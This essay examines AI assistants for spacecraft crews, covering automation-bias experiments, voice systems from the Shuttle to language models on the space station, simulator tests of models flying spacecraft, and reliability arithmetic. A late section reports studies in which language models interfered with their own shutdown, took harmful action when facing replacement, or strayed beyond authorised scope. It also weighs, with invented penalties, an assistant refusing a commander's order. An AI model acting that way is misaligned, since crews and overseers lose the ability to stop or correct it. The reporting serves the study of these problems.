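The type of failure that people experience in training matters. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on a similar simulation. Some experienced cases in which the alarm stayed silent during a fault, while the others only heard that failures might occur. Those who had experienced silent alarms were better at noticing faults that the system missed, but no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis. A training programme would therefore need to include both kinds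 of failure, and probably others that nobody has tested. This also limits how well training can prepare a crew for failures that the designers did not foresee.

Everyone in Anderson's survey wanted to help develop and train the AI they would use. Taking part could give them some of this experience, because people who help test a system usually see it go wrong.

Leaving part of the work to the crew is another possible remedy. It preserved manual skill in the AutoCAMS experiment, where students who carried out the repairs themselves kept improving. But half of the students who received a diagnosis and a list of actions still followed the wrong diagnosis, so doing the repairs did not make them better at judging the computer. Designers may have to address the two problems separately, using practice to maintain skill and better checking to improve judgement.

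A forced pause before the computer acts may improve checking. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with essentially the same simulation, in which the most automated assistant waited for a fixed time and then acted unless the person vetoed it. This assistant was at level 6, one level above the one that needed approval. People who used it spent more time checking than people who received only recommendations, and they performed better by hand after the automation failed completely. One reason may be that skipping the check could not speed up the repair. The comparison is less reliable because the groups were under different time pressure and improved a lot with practice. Still, it suggests that a higher level of automation does not always make a crew more passive.

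Up to 84% of Anderson's respondents wanted the AI's decisions to be fully explainable, but the evidence that explanations help is mixed. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found that transparency had the expected benefits for automation that controlled individual components, but they could not reproduce those benefits for automation that took over whole procedures. A ship's computer with broad authority would be closer to the second kind, so designers should test its explanations on crews before relying on them.

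The crew's other duties also affect how well they check the computer. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed earlier studies and concluded that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. An astronaut who is repairing a pump is less likely to review a request for approval properly. The computer could hold the request until the astronaut is free, if the fault can wait, or send it to someone less busy.

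Some engineers would also let the division of labour change during the work. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, defines this "adaptive automation" as changing the degree of automation in real time in response to conditions such as poor performance or high workload. It could give an astronaut more to do on a quiet day and less in an emergency. The NRC's review describes it as a promising way to reduce complacency and the loss of awareness and skill. On a spacecraft, it would carry the same danger as letting the computer decide whether its crew are fit to command.

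None of these measures directly helps people who looked at the right readings but did not take them in. The computer could require the astronaut to enter the key reading before it accepts an approval. Someone who typed in an abnormally low nitrogen flow might notice that it did not fit the diagnosis. These experiments did not test that idea, and people could learn to copy the numbers without taking them in either. The step would also add a few seconds to each approval, which would be acceptable for a faulty water analyser but perhaps not for a large hole in the hull.

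## Spacecraft assistants that talk

An astronaut with both hands inside a pump can read a gauge aloud more easily than type the number into a computer. Speech could therefore help the crew check a computer's advice, and it could also let them give it orders. Astronauts first commanded equipment by voice on the Space Shuttle in 1990. Most talking assistants since then have only answered questions or read out instructions, and none of the best-known ones has controlled an engine or a life-support system.

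### From a spoken request to an action

Suppose an astronaut says, "Turn off pump two." The computer has five things to do, and each can go wrong.

1. Speech recognition converts the sound into words. In a noisy cabin, "off" can come out as "on".
2. Interpretation converts the words into a particular command. If the ship has two cooling loops, each with its own pump two, the computer may choose the wrong loop.
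3. A check of authority establishes whether this person may give this order now. The computer might mistake a voice on the radio for the astronaut's, or apply a permission that should have ended with the last task.
4. Execution sends the command to the pump, which may not respond.
5. Read-back reports the result. A computer that only repeats the order will announce that the pump is off while it is still running, so it should measure the flow first.

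The computer can also repeat the order before carrying it out. Hearing "Turning off pump two, loop A" gives the astronaut a chance to correct a misheard word or the wrong loop.

A system that only answers questions also has to recognise and interpret speech, but then it looks something up and speaks the answer. A wrong answer does harm only if somebody acts on it, whereas a system that commands equipment can do harm directly. Needing a person to act gives some protection, but people sometimes follow wrong advice, as many of the AutoCAMS students did.

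Speech recognition is harder on a spacecraft than in an office. Salazar explains in *Human Systems Integration Approach in Implementing Voice-Control of Future Spacecraft Systems* that speech recognition works well when the signal is more than 25 decibels above the noise. The background noise on the International Space Station reaches about 60 decibels, according to the Russian site Ferra.ru (2026), so a voice would have to reach about 85 decibels at the microphone. That is easy with a headset, but someone speaking to a microphone across a module would have to shout. Calls from mission control are often louder than 85 decibels and can leak into the microphone. People also speak differently in noise, under stress and in weightlessness, where their sinuses don't drain.

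### Cameras on the Shuttle and procedures on the station

Salazar, a NASA engineer, describes two Shuttle flights, in October 1990 and the summer of 1996, on which astronauts controlled the television cameras by voice. The first system recognized only the voices of the two astronauts who had trained it. A word such as "activate" or "configure" opened a small group of commands, so the system had to distinguish only a few words at a time. "Stow cameras" triggered a series of commands that put away all four cargo bay cameras.

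On the first flight, the system recognised about 10% fewer words than it had on the ground. After the astronauts re-recorded the words in orbit, its accuracy averaged 97%. The second system adapted to its users as they spoke, and averaged 90%. If errors are independent, a system with 97% accuracy would recognise all the words in a five-word sequence 86% of the time, compared with 59% for a system with 90% accuracy.

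When the second system was unsure, it asked the astronaut which of three words he had said. The crews found these questions annoying, which is a problem for any design that relies on confirmation. One astronaut tried to keep a camera pointed at a place on Earth by voice, had trouble and went back to the switches. Speech works better for separate commands than for continuous steering, so it is a poor choice for flying a lander manually. The camera mounts were also imprecise, so the same correctly recognised command could leave a camera pointing in different directions.

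The engineers had kept the ordinary switch panel independent of the voice system, so if the voice system failed, the crew could still operate the cameras, though less conveniently.

Clarissa, which arrived on the space station around the start of 2005, read procedures aloud and had no control over equipment. *A Voice Enabled Procedure Browser for the International Space Station* (Rayner, Hockey and colleagues, 2005) lists five procedures in Clarissa's first version, three for testing water and two for maintaining spacesuits. Astronauts could ask it to move to another step, set a timer, record a voice note or take down a measurement, and it warned them if the measurement was out of range. The astronaut John Phillips tested it in orbit on 27 June 2005, according to Microsoft's *A Voice-Enabled Procedure Navigator for the International Space Station*.

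Clarissa, a voice assistant that read procedures to space station astronauts, had to adapt the written text because one procedure covered up to three spacesuits. It first asked which suits needed a given operation, then read the steps once for each. The people who approve station procedures had to be persuaded that the spoken version was equivalent to the written one. Although Clarissa did not operate equipment, a wrong question about the suits could make an astronaut skip a step.

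Rayner and colleagues tested the software on 8,158 recorded utterances before Phillips used it. Their best version failed on 6.0% of them, finding no meaning in 1.0% and the wrong meaning in 5.0%. When they gave it perfect transcripts instead of the recordings, it failed on 1.6%, so nearly three quarters of the errors came from speech recognition.

Clarissa's microphone stayed open to leave the astronaut's hands free, so the software also had to decide which remarks to ignore. In a test with 10,409 recordings, the best version made three kinds of mistake:

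- It rejected 4.3% of the requests that it had understood correctly.
- It accepted 28.1% of the requests that it had misunderstood.
- It accepted 4.7% of the remarks that nobody had addressed to it.

Combining the two tests gives a rough rate of wrong responses. If Clarissa misunderstands 5.0% of requests and accepts 28.1% of those, it responds wrongly to about 1.4% of requests. In a session with 40 requests and 100 remarks between colleagues, it would on average respond wrongly to less than one request but respond to nearly five of the remarks. On a ship where the computer can act on what it hears, an astronaut who tells a colleague "we could always close the valve" might be more likely to cause an accident than one who gives an order.

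Clarissa stored the complete state of the conversation after each exchange, so it could undo a mistake by returning to an earlier state. This works when a user loses their place in a procedure, but it would not bring back air that had escaped through a valve.

### Assistants with part of their brain on Earth

In 2017 Grady Booch, chief scientist of an IBM project based on the company's Watson AI system, told a conference on Mars missions that IBM was not building HAL. He then added in a stage whisper, "But we're building something awfully close to it" (SpaceNews, 2017). He imagined Watson in the walls of a spacecraft, always listening, on a voyage too far from Earth for mission control to help.

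The version that flew a year later was a floating ball that needed a connection to Earth. CIMON, built by Airbus for the German space agency DLR, reached the station in July 2018 and first worked with the astronaut Alexander Gerst that November, for 90 minutes. According to 50skyshades' *Crew assistant CIMON successfully completes first tasks in space*, the station sent the sound of a question through a satellite link to IBM's computers on the ground, which turned it into text, interpreted it, composed an answer and sent back speech. On Mars, the signal's travel time alone would delay each reply by at least six minutes.

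CIMON could show instructions, search for objects and take pictures, and its fans let it turn toward the person speaking. It controlled its own movements, cameras and loudspeaker, but not the station. Discover's *Meet CIMON-2, a New and Improved AI Robot Astronaut* reports that Gerst asked for his favourite song and then could not get CIMON to stop playing it. CIMON accused him of being mean and asked, "Don't you like it here with me?"

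The reply was humanlike but did not help Gerst solve the problem. CIMON might have misheard him, misinterpreted him or failed to carry out the command, and each would need a different remedy. A plainer reply, such as "I heard you say stop, but the player is not responding", would have been more useful because Gerst would have known which failure to address.

A second version, CIMON-2, had its first tests in February 2020 with the astronaut Luca Parmitano. DLR's *CIMON-2 makes its debut on the ISS* (2020) reports that it flew to a particular laboratory rack and took pictures and video on his command. It could also analyse the emotion in an astronaut's language and adjust its manner. That analysis ran on a computer in Frankfurt, according to SpaceWatch.Global. DLR calls the new hardware and software highly effective but gives no error rates, so CIMON-2's tests are hard to compare with Clarissa's.

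Callisto combined Amazon's Alexa voice assistant with a video-conferencing system in a briefcase-sized box inside the Orion capsule. It flew around the Moon on the uncrewed Artemis I mission in late 2022 and could work partly without contact with Earth. Rob Chambers of Lockheed Martin, which led the project, explains in *Alexa, turn on the lights* (Gebhardt, 2022) that the software had to learn that "How fast am I going?" means "How fast is Orion going?" Developers wrote more than a thousand phrases to train it to find such information in the capsule's own data.

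Amazon adapted Alexa to handle some requests on board because a question that needed the internet could take about ten seconds to answer. The radio signal took only about three seconds for the round trip, and most of the delay came from passing the request between computer systems. Callisto could also switch the cabin lights, but it had no connection to propulsion or life support. Chambers said, "Alexa can't abort the mission or fire an engine."

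No crew was aboard, so people in mission control spoke to Callisto over the radio. Lockheed Martin's *Callisto* lists an actress, a former congressman and groups of students among the guests. Their different voices and accents helped test speech recognition in a metal cabin. But none of them had to rely on an answer, and none was tired, ill or in danger.

### Language models in orbit

Clarissa and Callisto could respond only to requests their developers had anticipated fairly closely. A language model accepts almost any question, so it is more useful, but its mistakes are harder to list in advance.

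Booz Allen, a consulting company, and Meta, which makes the Llama language models, tested Space Llama on the space station on 24 April 2025. Astronauts can ask it about repairs in plain English, and it answers from technical documents and lists its sources. It runs on small computers aboard and needs no connection to Earth. It mainly finds and summarises documents, and its role does not include commanding equipment. Reim reports in *Booz Allen, Meta Test 'Space Llama' AI System On Space Station* that it was "fully functional" in the test and at technology readiness level 8. The highest level, 9, is for technology that has proved itself on missions.

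Booz Allen also claims that safeguards guarantee Space Llama will never hallucinate, or state something false that its sources do not support. No ordinary test could prove that. By the formula for flawless flights, Space Llama would have to answer about 3,000 questions in a row correctly to show, at 95% confidence, that fewer than one answer in 1,000 was false, and the result would apply only to questions like those in the test. The list of sources is a better safeguard, if the astronaut has time to open them.

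A cargo ship launched on 15 July 2025 carried computers to China's Tiangong station for a language model called Wukong AI. China in Space's *AI Assists Taikonauts on Tiangong* describes one model on the station and another on Earth with the computing power for deeper analysis. Like Space Llama, Wukong AI answers questions and does not operate the station. The day before a spacewalk, Chen Dong and Wang Jie asked it for the work schedule, and it supplied a checklist with links to documents.

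Wang called its content "highly comprehensive", according to China Daily. His opinion counts because he had to prepare for a real spacewalk. But a missing step is much harder to notice than a wrong one, especially for someone who uses the list to learn the steps.

By April 2026, cosmonauts on the Russian part of the International Space Station were using a language model that also ran without computers on the ground. The cosmonaut Sergei Kud-Sverchkov said in *ИИ впервые в космосе* (Mail.ru, 2026) that it kept records of radio sessions, drafted messages to Earth and compiled reports. He said this was the first time a crew on the station had used a large language model. If he is right, the Space Llama test a year earlier only checked that system, and astronauts did not use it for their work.

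The Russian model's developers had adapted it to noise, abbreviations and a mixture of Russian and English, but these still caused trouble after three months. Back on Earth in July, Kud-Sverchkov said the system was still in testing and had not yet become a real assistant to the crew (Sputnik, 2026).

| System | First use in space | Where it processed language | What it could act on |
|---|---|---|---|
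| Shuttle voice commands | 1990 | Aboard | Television cameras |
| Clarissa | 2005 | Aboard | Its own display, timers and notes |
| CIMON | 2018 | On Earth | Its own movements, cameras and loudspeaker |
| Callisto | 2022 | Both | Cabin lights |
| Space Llama | 2025 | Aboard | Nothing; it answers questions |
| Wukong AI | 2025 | Both | Nothing; it answers questions |
| Russian language model | 2026 | Aboard | Records, messages and reports |

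The assistants have become much better at language since 1990 but have not gained authority over the vehicle. The Shuttle's simple word recogniser could move hardware that none of the language models could. Designers may give future assistants more control. Ferra.ru reported in April 2026 that the deputy head of Russia's cosmonaut training centre had suggested that a voice assistant could eventually operate scientific equipment during spacewalks, and that a robot could fetch a drifting cosmonaut on a spoken command.

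### A medical assistant for crews

A Mars crew may have no doctor, or its doctor may fall ill. NASA and Google have developed the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant to help the person responsible for the crew's health diagnose and treat illness without waiting for advice from Earth. In *How Google and NASA are testing AI for medical care in space*, Kelly (2025) describes it as a proof of concept trained on spaceflight literature.

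Nelson, Al and colleagues (2025), in *Objective Structured Clinical Evaluation (OSCE)*, gave the assistant a type of practical exam that medical schools use. Examiners in such an exam mark how a candidate handles a simulated patient. The assistant, based on Meta's Llama 3.1 model, had to take a history, guide the physical examination, consider possible diagnoses and propose a plan of care. Three physicians, one of them an astronaut, marked it on three cases:

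| Patient's complaint | Score |
|---|---|
| Flank pain | 74% |
| Ear pain | 80% |
| Ankle injury | 88% |

These figures are marks for the whole consultation, so a score of 74% does not mean that the assistant would diagnose 74 patients in 100 correctly. Nelson and colleagues report in their abstract that it did better on diagnosis than on treatment and sometimes had difficulty with complex cases. The weakest case, flank pain, is worrying for a long voyage because kidney stones can cause it, and weightlessness makes stones more likely by drawing calcium out of the bones.

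The three physicians' marks had correlations between 0.74 and nearly 1, so they found the same things strong or weak, although one could still have marked more generously than another. Three cases are too few to estimate how the assistant would handle the range of illness on a three-year mission. The exam also didn't compare a crew member using the assistant with the same person using a good medical manual, which is the comparison a mission planner needs most.

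Since then the developers have added equipment. In a demonstration at NASA's Johnson Space Center, the assistant guided a person acting as crew medical officer through another case of flank pain, including an ultrasound scan for a kidney stone. Ejenta's *Intelligent Systems to Support Crew Health and Performance During Earth-Independent Medical Operations* describes the assistant as a prototype that NASA does not use for operational decisions. Le (2026), in *NASA Human Research Program’s Continue Using of AI Technology*, reports that the ultrasound device worked with the assistant in real time during a simulated mission.

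The early prototype relied on remote computers, so it would not have served its purpose on the way to Mars. By June 2026, NASA was testing a version that runs entirely offline on the ground-based twin of a computer aboard the space station. Tarre (2026) reports in *NASA tests offline medical AI assistant for astronauts* that this version can analyse images as well as text, and that its developers will refine it on Earth before showing it to NASA's leaders. The developers should repeat the exam on this version, since the 2025 scores are from an earlier one and changing the model or computer could raise or lower them.

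### What a voice adds

Speech suits tasks such as an ultrasound scan, where one hand holds the probe, the other may have to steady the patient, and the operator needs to watch the image. Salazar makes the same argument for spacewalks and camera work. Speech is also quick for simple questions. An astronaut can ask for the cabin temperature without finding the right page among the more than 100 on Orion's displays.

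When an astronaut talks to the computer, crewmates nearby can hear both sides. If the computer repeats an order for the wrong pump, a colleague at the other end of the module may notice, whereas only the person holding a tablet can see a mistake typed on it. This works only when the other crew members are awake and within earshot.

Speech is less suited to explanations. A listener cannot look back at an earlier number or open a source that the assistant names. On the Shuttle, astronauts could not keep track of their place in the command menu even with a one-line display. A spoken diagnosis therefore needs a screen showing the measurements, so that the crew can check whether a fluent explanation fits them.

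A humanlike voice might also make people trust an assistant more than its accuracy justifies. There is little direct evidence on whether this happens to astronauts. Anderson cites two studies of voice assistants on Earth. In one, patients liked taking an anxiety test through Alexa, and in the other, voice assistants reduced loneliness among older adults. Anderson compares that loneliness with the isolation of a long flight. But patients and older adults differ from astronauts in training and circumstances, and a person can enjoy an assistant's company without trusting its diagnosis of a faulty pump.

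An experiment could measure the effect by giving one group a wrong diagnosis as text and another the same diagnosis in a warm voice. The AutoCAMS students suggest a starting point, since 43% of them followed wrong advice from an assistant that they read on a screen. Suppose a voice raised that to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level, researchers would need roughly:

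people per group = 7.84 × [0.43 × 0.57 + 0.60 × 0.40] / (0.60 − 0.43)² ≈ 132

That is 264 people, more than twice the 123 whom Anderson invited to her survey. If all 123 took part, the experiment could reliably detect only a much larger effect, a rise to about 67%. Testing each astronaut repeatedly would not solve the problem, because people become more careful once they have seen an assistant fail. Researchers will probably have to rely on pilots or other trained operators and accept some doubt about how well the results apply to a crew.

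Designers can act before the evidence is available. CIMON-2 could adapt its manner to the astronaut's mood, which has nothing to do with whether its answer is right. An assistant that keeps the same tone whatever the astronaut's mood, and states its confidence level and the reasons for it, would help the crew judge its answers.

### When the assistant disagrees

Suppose a ship on its way to Mars has two cooling pumps, A and B. The commander, working beside the pumps, tells the assistant, "Shut down pump B." The assistant can carry out the order, but its measurements show that pump A is failing. It calculates that without B, the computers that run life support will overheat in 20 minutes.

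The commander may be right. Perhaps she can smell burning from pump B, which the assistant cannot detect. Or she may have confused the two pumps. The assistant could respond in four ways, which are compared below using invented penalties. Losing the life-support computers carries a penalty of 100, and each minute that a burning pump keeps running adds 6.

If the assistant complies silently, a correct order takes effect at once, but a mistaken one results in the full loss of 100. Silence has a hidden drawback even when her order is correct, because she needs to know that the remaining pump is failing.

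The assistant could instead state its objection and then comply: "Pump A is losing flow. Without B, life support will overheat in 20 minutes. I will stop B in ten seconds unless you cancel." If she is right, the delay causes a loss of 1. If she is wrong and cancels half the time, the average loss is 50.

Asking a second person to confirm might take a minute, a loss of 6. A colleague who looks at the flow readings could catch 80% of mistaken orders, leaving an average loss of 20. If the colleague agrees only because the commander sounds certain, asking is no better than the simple objection and takes longer.

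If the assistant refuses, the commander has to reach a manual switch, which takes five minutes. If pump B really is burning, that delay causes a loss of 30. If she is wrong, the delay gives her time to reconsider, and if she does so in nine cases out of ten, the average loss is 10.

| Response | Cost if the commander is right | Average cost if she is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Silent compliance | 0 | 100 |
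| Objection, then compliance | 1 | 50 |
| Second person's confirmation | 6 | 20 |
| Refusal | 30 | 10 |

Which is best depends on w, the probability that an order is wrong when the assistant disagrees with it:

expected cost = (1 − w) × cost if right + w × cost if wrong

With these values, silence is best only if w, the share of disagreements with the crew in which the assistant is right, is below about 2%. Objecting and then complying is best from there to about 14%, requiring a second person's confirmation is best from 14% to about 71%, and refusing is best above that.

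An assistant can be accurate overall and still be wrong in most of its objections. Suppose that 1% of the crew's orders are wrong, and that the assistant disagrees with 90% of the wrong orders and 2% of the sound ones. Only about 31% of the orders it disputes would be wrong, so it should ask a second person to check them. If it disagreed with 10% of sound orders, the figure would fall to about 8%, and the crew would soon learn to ignore its objections.

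The figures for refusal also apply only if there is a manual switch. Without one, a burning pump would keep running until the assistant shut it off. A second person may also be asleep or outside the ship, so the assistant needs a time limit for the reply and a rule for what to do if none comes. If a pump restarts easily, the assistant could stop it when time runs out and keep warning the crew. An order that nobody can reverse would justify a longer wait.

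An assistant that objects to an order should first repeat it, so that the commander can correct anything it misheard. "Pump B" sounds a lot like "pump D", and Clarissa gave about 1.4 wrong responses per 100 requests. At that rate, if a crew gave a mistaken order 1% of the time, the assistant would mishear orders more often than the crew got them wrong.

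## Tests of current AI models as decision-makers

The language models that have flown so far answer questions and draft messages. In simulators, researchers have also let language models steer spacecraft, plan missions and respond to faults.

### Flying in a video game

*Language Models are Spacecraft Operators* (Rodriguez-Fernandez, Carrasco and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that took second place in a public contest for software that flies spacecraft. The contest runs inside Kerbal Space Program, a video game with fairly accurate orbits. In the task the team studied most, one craft must get as close as possible to another, which flees at full thrust once the pursuer comes within a set distance.

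In *Large Language Models as Autonomous Spacecraft Operators in Kerbal Space Program*, Carrasco, Rodriguez-Fernandez and Linares (2025) compared two language models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and a small version of Meta's LLaMA 3, with a human player and with conventional software. At each step, a program writes out the positions and speeds of the two spacecraft as text. The model replies with directions of thrust, such as forward, left and up, and the game fires the engines.

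| Pilot | Average closest approach | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Human player | 6 m | not given |
| GPT-3.5, shown a worked example and told to reason step by step | 22 m | 0% |
| LLaMA 3, trained on 25 recorded flights | 29 m | 0% |
| The simple autopilot that made those recordings | 36 m | not given |
| Best conventional controller | 48 m | not given |
| LLaMA 3, untrained for the task | 141 m | 9% |
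| GPT-3.5, untrained for the task | 200 to 328 m in two sets of runs | about 37% |

LLaMA 3 learned from the autopilot's flights and then beat it, which is impressive for a program that handles the whole problem as text. But the distances cover only successful runs. A run counted as failed when the model gave an invalid command and the game stopped or the craft froze. The untrained GPT-3.5's average therefore leaves out more than a third of its flights, and those failures would matter most to a crew.

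The zeros in the last column also need careful reading because the number of runs may be small. The 9.09% failure rate for untrained LLaMA 3 is what one failure in 11 runs would give. If the trained version also flew 11 times, its true failure rate could be as high as 24% even with no failures recorded.

The trained LLaMA 3 was also slow, taking about 3.3 seconds to answer, and Carrasco and colleagues blame the delay for its clunky flying. Two craft closing at 20 metres per second would move about 66 metres nearer to each other in that time. Both models are old, and today's are far more capable, but a model that reasons at length before it answers can be even slower.

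*Visual Language Models as Operator Agents in the Space Domain* (2025) extends the approach to models that can interpret images. *SpaceMind* (2026) describes 192 runs in which such a model used a camera and a laser rangefinder to practise approaching satellites for servicing, some in a simulator and others with a robot in a laboratory. Even if all the runs had succeeded, the true failure rate could have been as high as 1.5%.

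### Plans, faults and memory

Planning suits a language model better than steering, because a delay of a few seconds seldom matters. *AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems built on language models on 35 planning problems, such as scheduling observations and designing groups of satellites. A separate program checked whether each plan was possible and how much it achieved. On several of the seven types of problem, the best systems came close to or beat specialised planning software. Weaker systems often failed to produce valid plans that achieved much, and even the best did less well on problems that relied heavily on geometry or design.

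The successful systems wrote their own planning code and corrected it using the checker's feedback. A ship's computer could work the same way on anything a simple program can check, such as a battery schedule. A checker for the decision to abandon a module would be harder to write.

*A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) reports a test of three language models on spacecraft faults. Each model read a description of the fault, the signal delay and the time available, then chose a response from a fixed list. The best model, Llama 3.3, chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 0% for a rule that always took the cautious option.

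The second figure makes the first less impressive. If the cautious rule was never right, the test had no case where caution was correct, so a bias toward acting would not have lowered a model's score. On a real ship, the right response is often to wait. Choosing from a fixed list also leaves out the hardest part of fault management, which is thinking of a response that nobody has listed.

Neither test lasted long enough to show whether a model remembers what it did last month. *AstroMemBench* (2026) tests this with 2,240 cases in which a spacecraft agent needs its own history. It measures memory by its effects, including whether the agent finishes the task and stays within safety limits. Scores depended on which memory system the agent had. A fault that CASE's developers found in their own program shows why memory matters on a ship. The program would have tried to start life-support equipment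 that was already running.

### Learned motion on the space station

A much narrower kind of AI has already helped guide a robot near a crew. Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot 30 centimetres wide, flies around the International Space Station on jets of cabin air. *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station* (Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone, 2025) describes a test on 13 February 2025 in which Astrobee flew paths that a neural network had helped to plan.

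In this test, Astrobee's conventional planner starts from a guess at the path, normally a straight line, and improves it repeatedly until it respects the limits on speed, thrust and distance from obstacles. Banerjee and colleagues trained the network on about 11,000 solved examples from a simulated station module to supply a better first guess. Stanford University (2025) emphasises that the conventional planner still enforced all the safety limits.

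| Type of path | Planning time from a straight line | Planning time from the network's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Movement without rotation | 8.3 s | 8.9 s |
| Movement with rotation | 2.6 s | 1.1 s |
| Obstacles like those in training | 14.3 s | 7.0 s |
| Obstacles unlike those in training | 11.2 s | 12.7 s |

The last row is the most useful one for the argument over full autonomy. Faced with unfamiliar obstacles, the network usually proposed a path straight through them, and the planner had to repair it. This is the failure that critics of learned systems predict, but here it cost a second and a half of planning time and nothing else. (The obstacles existed only in software, so a collision would have done no damage anyway.)

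The planner's guarantee depends on knowing where the robot is. Astrobee finds its position by recognising features on the station's walls, and in parts of the module with few features, its estimate drifted even when the planned path was good. The team chose areas with many features, kept rotation to a minimum and had operators on Earth ready to take over. The session lasted four hours and covered 18 paths.

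The US Naval Research Laboratory let a learned program control Astrobee directly. According to GovCIO Media's *NRL Demonstrates First Reinforcement Learning Robot Control in Space*, a fail-safe would switch back to the standard controller if the robot strayed too far from its intended position or angle. The fail-safe acts only after an error has begun, so the designers must set limits tight enough to leave the robot room to stop. Banerjee and colleagues' planner checks a path before the robot moves, which is safer but requires a good model of the surroundings.

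### The robot that fetches a bag

NASA and Google are also developing a robot to help a crew's medical officer. In early laboratory trials, it located and moved a medical bag 85% of the time, according to Jim Kelly, a Google vice president cited in TechRadar's *Google is building NASA a robot doctor*. If an astronaut had severe back pain, the robot might bring the ultrasound equipment and help position it, while a person read the images and chose the treatment. Infobae's *Google y la NASA desarrollan un robot* (2026) reports that the robot practises in a virtual environment and that its trained models can run on small, low-power computers without a link to Earth. Google calls the project a proof of concept, and no space-ready version exists.

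The precision of the 85% figure depends on the number of trials. With 17 successes in 20, the true success rate could plausibly be from 62% to 97%.

An 85% success rate may be good enough for fetching a bag. If a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, the robot gets the bag within two tries about 98% of the time. If the robot failed because it could not recognise the bag, trying again won't help, but an astronaut can go and get the bag.

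### Why average success is the wrong measure

Life support allows fewer second tries, and the crew have to survive all of the computer's decisions, including the worst. If each decision succeeds with probability r, and failures are independent, then:

chance that n decisions all succeed = rⁿ

For one situation, most of Anderson's respondents set the minimum at 99% per decision. A computer that was right 99% of the time would get 100 decisions in a row right only about 37% of the time. At 99.99%, it would get 1,000 in a row right about 90% of the time. To have a 99.9% chance of making 1,000 decisions without an error, it could be wrong only about once in a million decisions.

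Independence means that one error makes the next neither more nor less likely. Real errors tend to cluster, because a broken sensor or a strange situation can spoil a whole series of decisions. For the same average accuracy, clustering makes perfect voyages more likely but the other voyages worse. Suppose a computer gets every decision wrong on one voyage in 100 and every decision right on the other 99. It still averages 99%, but 99% of its voyages are perfect, instead of the 37% expected if errors were independent.

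The formula also treats every error as final, although a person or another computer may catch it. The following figures all assume that each computer is right 99% of the time. The second row assumes that a person catches 57% of the computer's errors, as the AutoCAMS students did, and ignores the chance that the person might change a right decision to a wrong one. The last two rows assume that a vote is wrong whenever at least two of the three computers are wrong.

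| Arrangement | Chance that 100 decisions leave no uncorrected error |
|---|---|
| One computer, unchecked | 37% |
| One computer, checked by a person who catches 57% of its errors | 65% |
| Three computers that vote, with independent errors | 97% |
| Three computers that vote, with half of each one's errors common to all three | 60% |

Three copies of one language model would share many mistakes, so they are probably closer to the last row than to the row above it. On these figures, adding a fairly careless human checker helps slightly more than adding two extra copies.

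### Half the time and most of the time

General-purpose AI models can succeed often at a task without being dependable at it. The research organisation METR gives AI systems software tasks and compares the results with the time skilled people need for the same work. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimates that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks that take about 3 hours.

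METR fits its results to a curve that can be extended to higher success rates, at least on paper. If the curve runs through both of those figures, treating the first as exactly 16 hours, then for a task of t hours:

odds of success = (16 / t)^0.83

Odds of 4 to 1 correspond to a success rate of 80%. A rate of 99% needs odds of 99 to 1, which the curve reaches for tasks that take a person just under 4 minutes. For 99.99%, the task would have to take a person less than a second. These last two figures are unreliable, because the curve comes from tasks on which models fail far more often, and failures on very short tasks may have different causes. They still show that a 16-hour horizon is weak evidence about whether a model could be trusted to operate a valve.

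METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and it calls the figures it published in June 2026 for a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, not robust. The tasks all involve software, not spacecraft operations. A model writing software can often run its code, see an error and try again, which would not be possible on a ship losing air. However, many spacecraft decisions are much simpler than a day of programming.

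### Correction and shutdown

A computer could be very good at its job and still resist being stopped. The off-switch game gives reasons a machine might resist, and researchers have tested whether existing models do.

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), of the AI safety group Palisade Research, gave language models a series of simple problems and warned them that a shutdown would come before they finished. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, they report that several leading models sometimes interfered with the shutdown to complete the work, even when instructed not to. How often this happened varied greatly with the model and the wording of the prompt.

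Other tests create a conflict closer to HAL's. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave 16 models a goal at a fictional company. The company then changed direction or planned to replace them. Models from every developer in the study took harmful action in at least some runs.

The best criticism of the shutdown tests is that the models may have been confused. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argue in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that Palisade's models were told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which mattered more. When they stated explicitly that shutdown came first, the models they tested complied every time. Lynch and colleagues concede a related weakness in their own work, since their scenarios gave the models few options besides failing or doing harm. A real employer would usually offer other options.

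This criticism is convincing about motive but much less reassuring about spacecraft, because a ship's computer would collect years of instructions from different people, and some would conflict. In Clarke's novel, HAL's trouble also begins with two orders that nobody had ranked. Emergencies also tend to remove the good options. Designers can at least follow the practical advice and give the crew's stop command an explicit priority that no later instruction can change. They would then need to test it in many situations, since 100 compliant responses in a row are still compatible with a refusal rate of 3%.

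OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, suggests that developers take the wider problem seriously. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, attributes the decision to tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

Opponents of full autonomy can point out that a leading developer could not yet make its newest model stick to its assigned task. Supporters can reply that testing worked as intended, since it revealed the problem before release. Either way, the case strengthens the argument for building limits into a spacecraft's wiring.

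### Whether AI is ready to run a ship

In the Science News magazine article *AI is not ready to fly solo in space*, Tremper (2026) argues that AI is not yet intelligent enough to navigate the unknown and keep travellers safe. Camp (2026) summarises the argument in *Space tech*, for the same magazine, writing that AI models are excellent at processing large amounts of data but struggle with unprecedented events, and that a miscalculation in space can be fatal. She concludes that the software should do the heavy computing while human experts make the final decisions.

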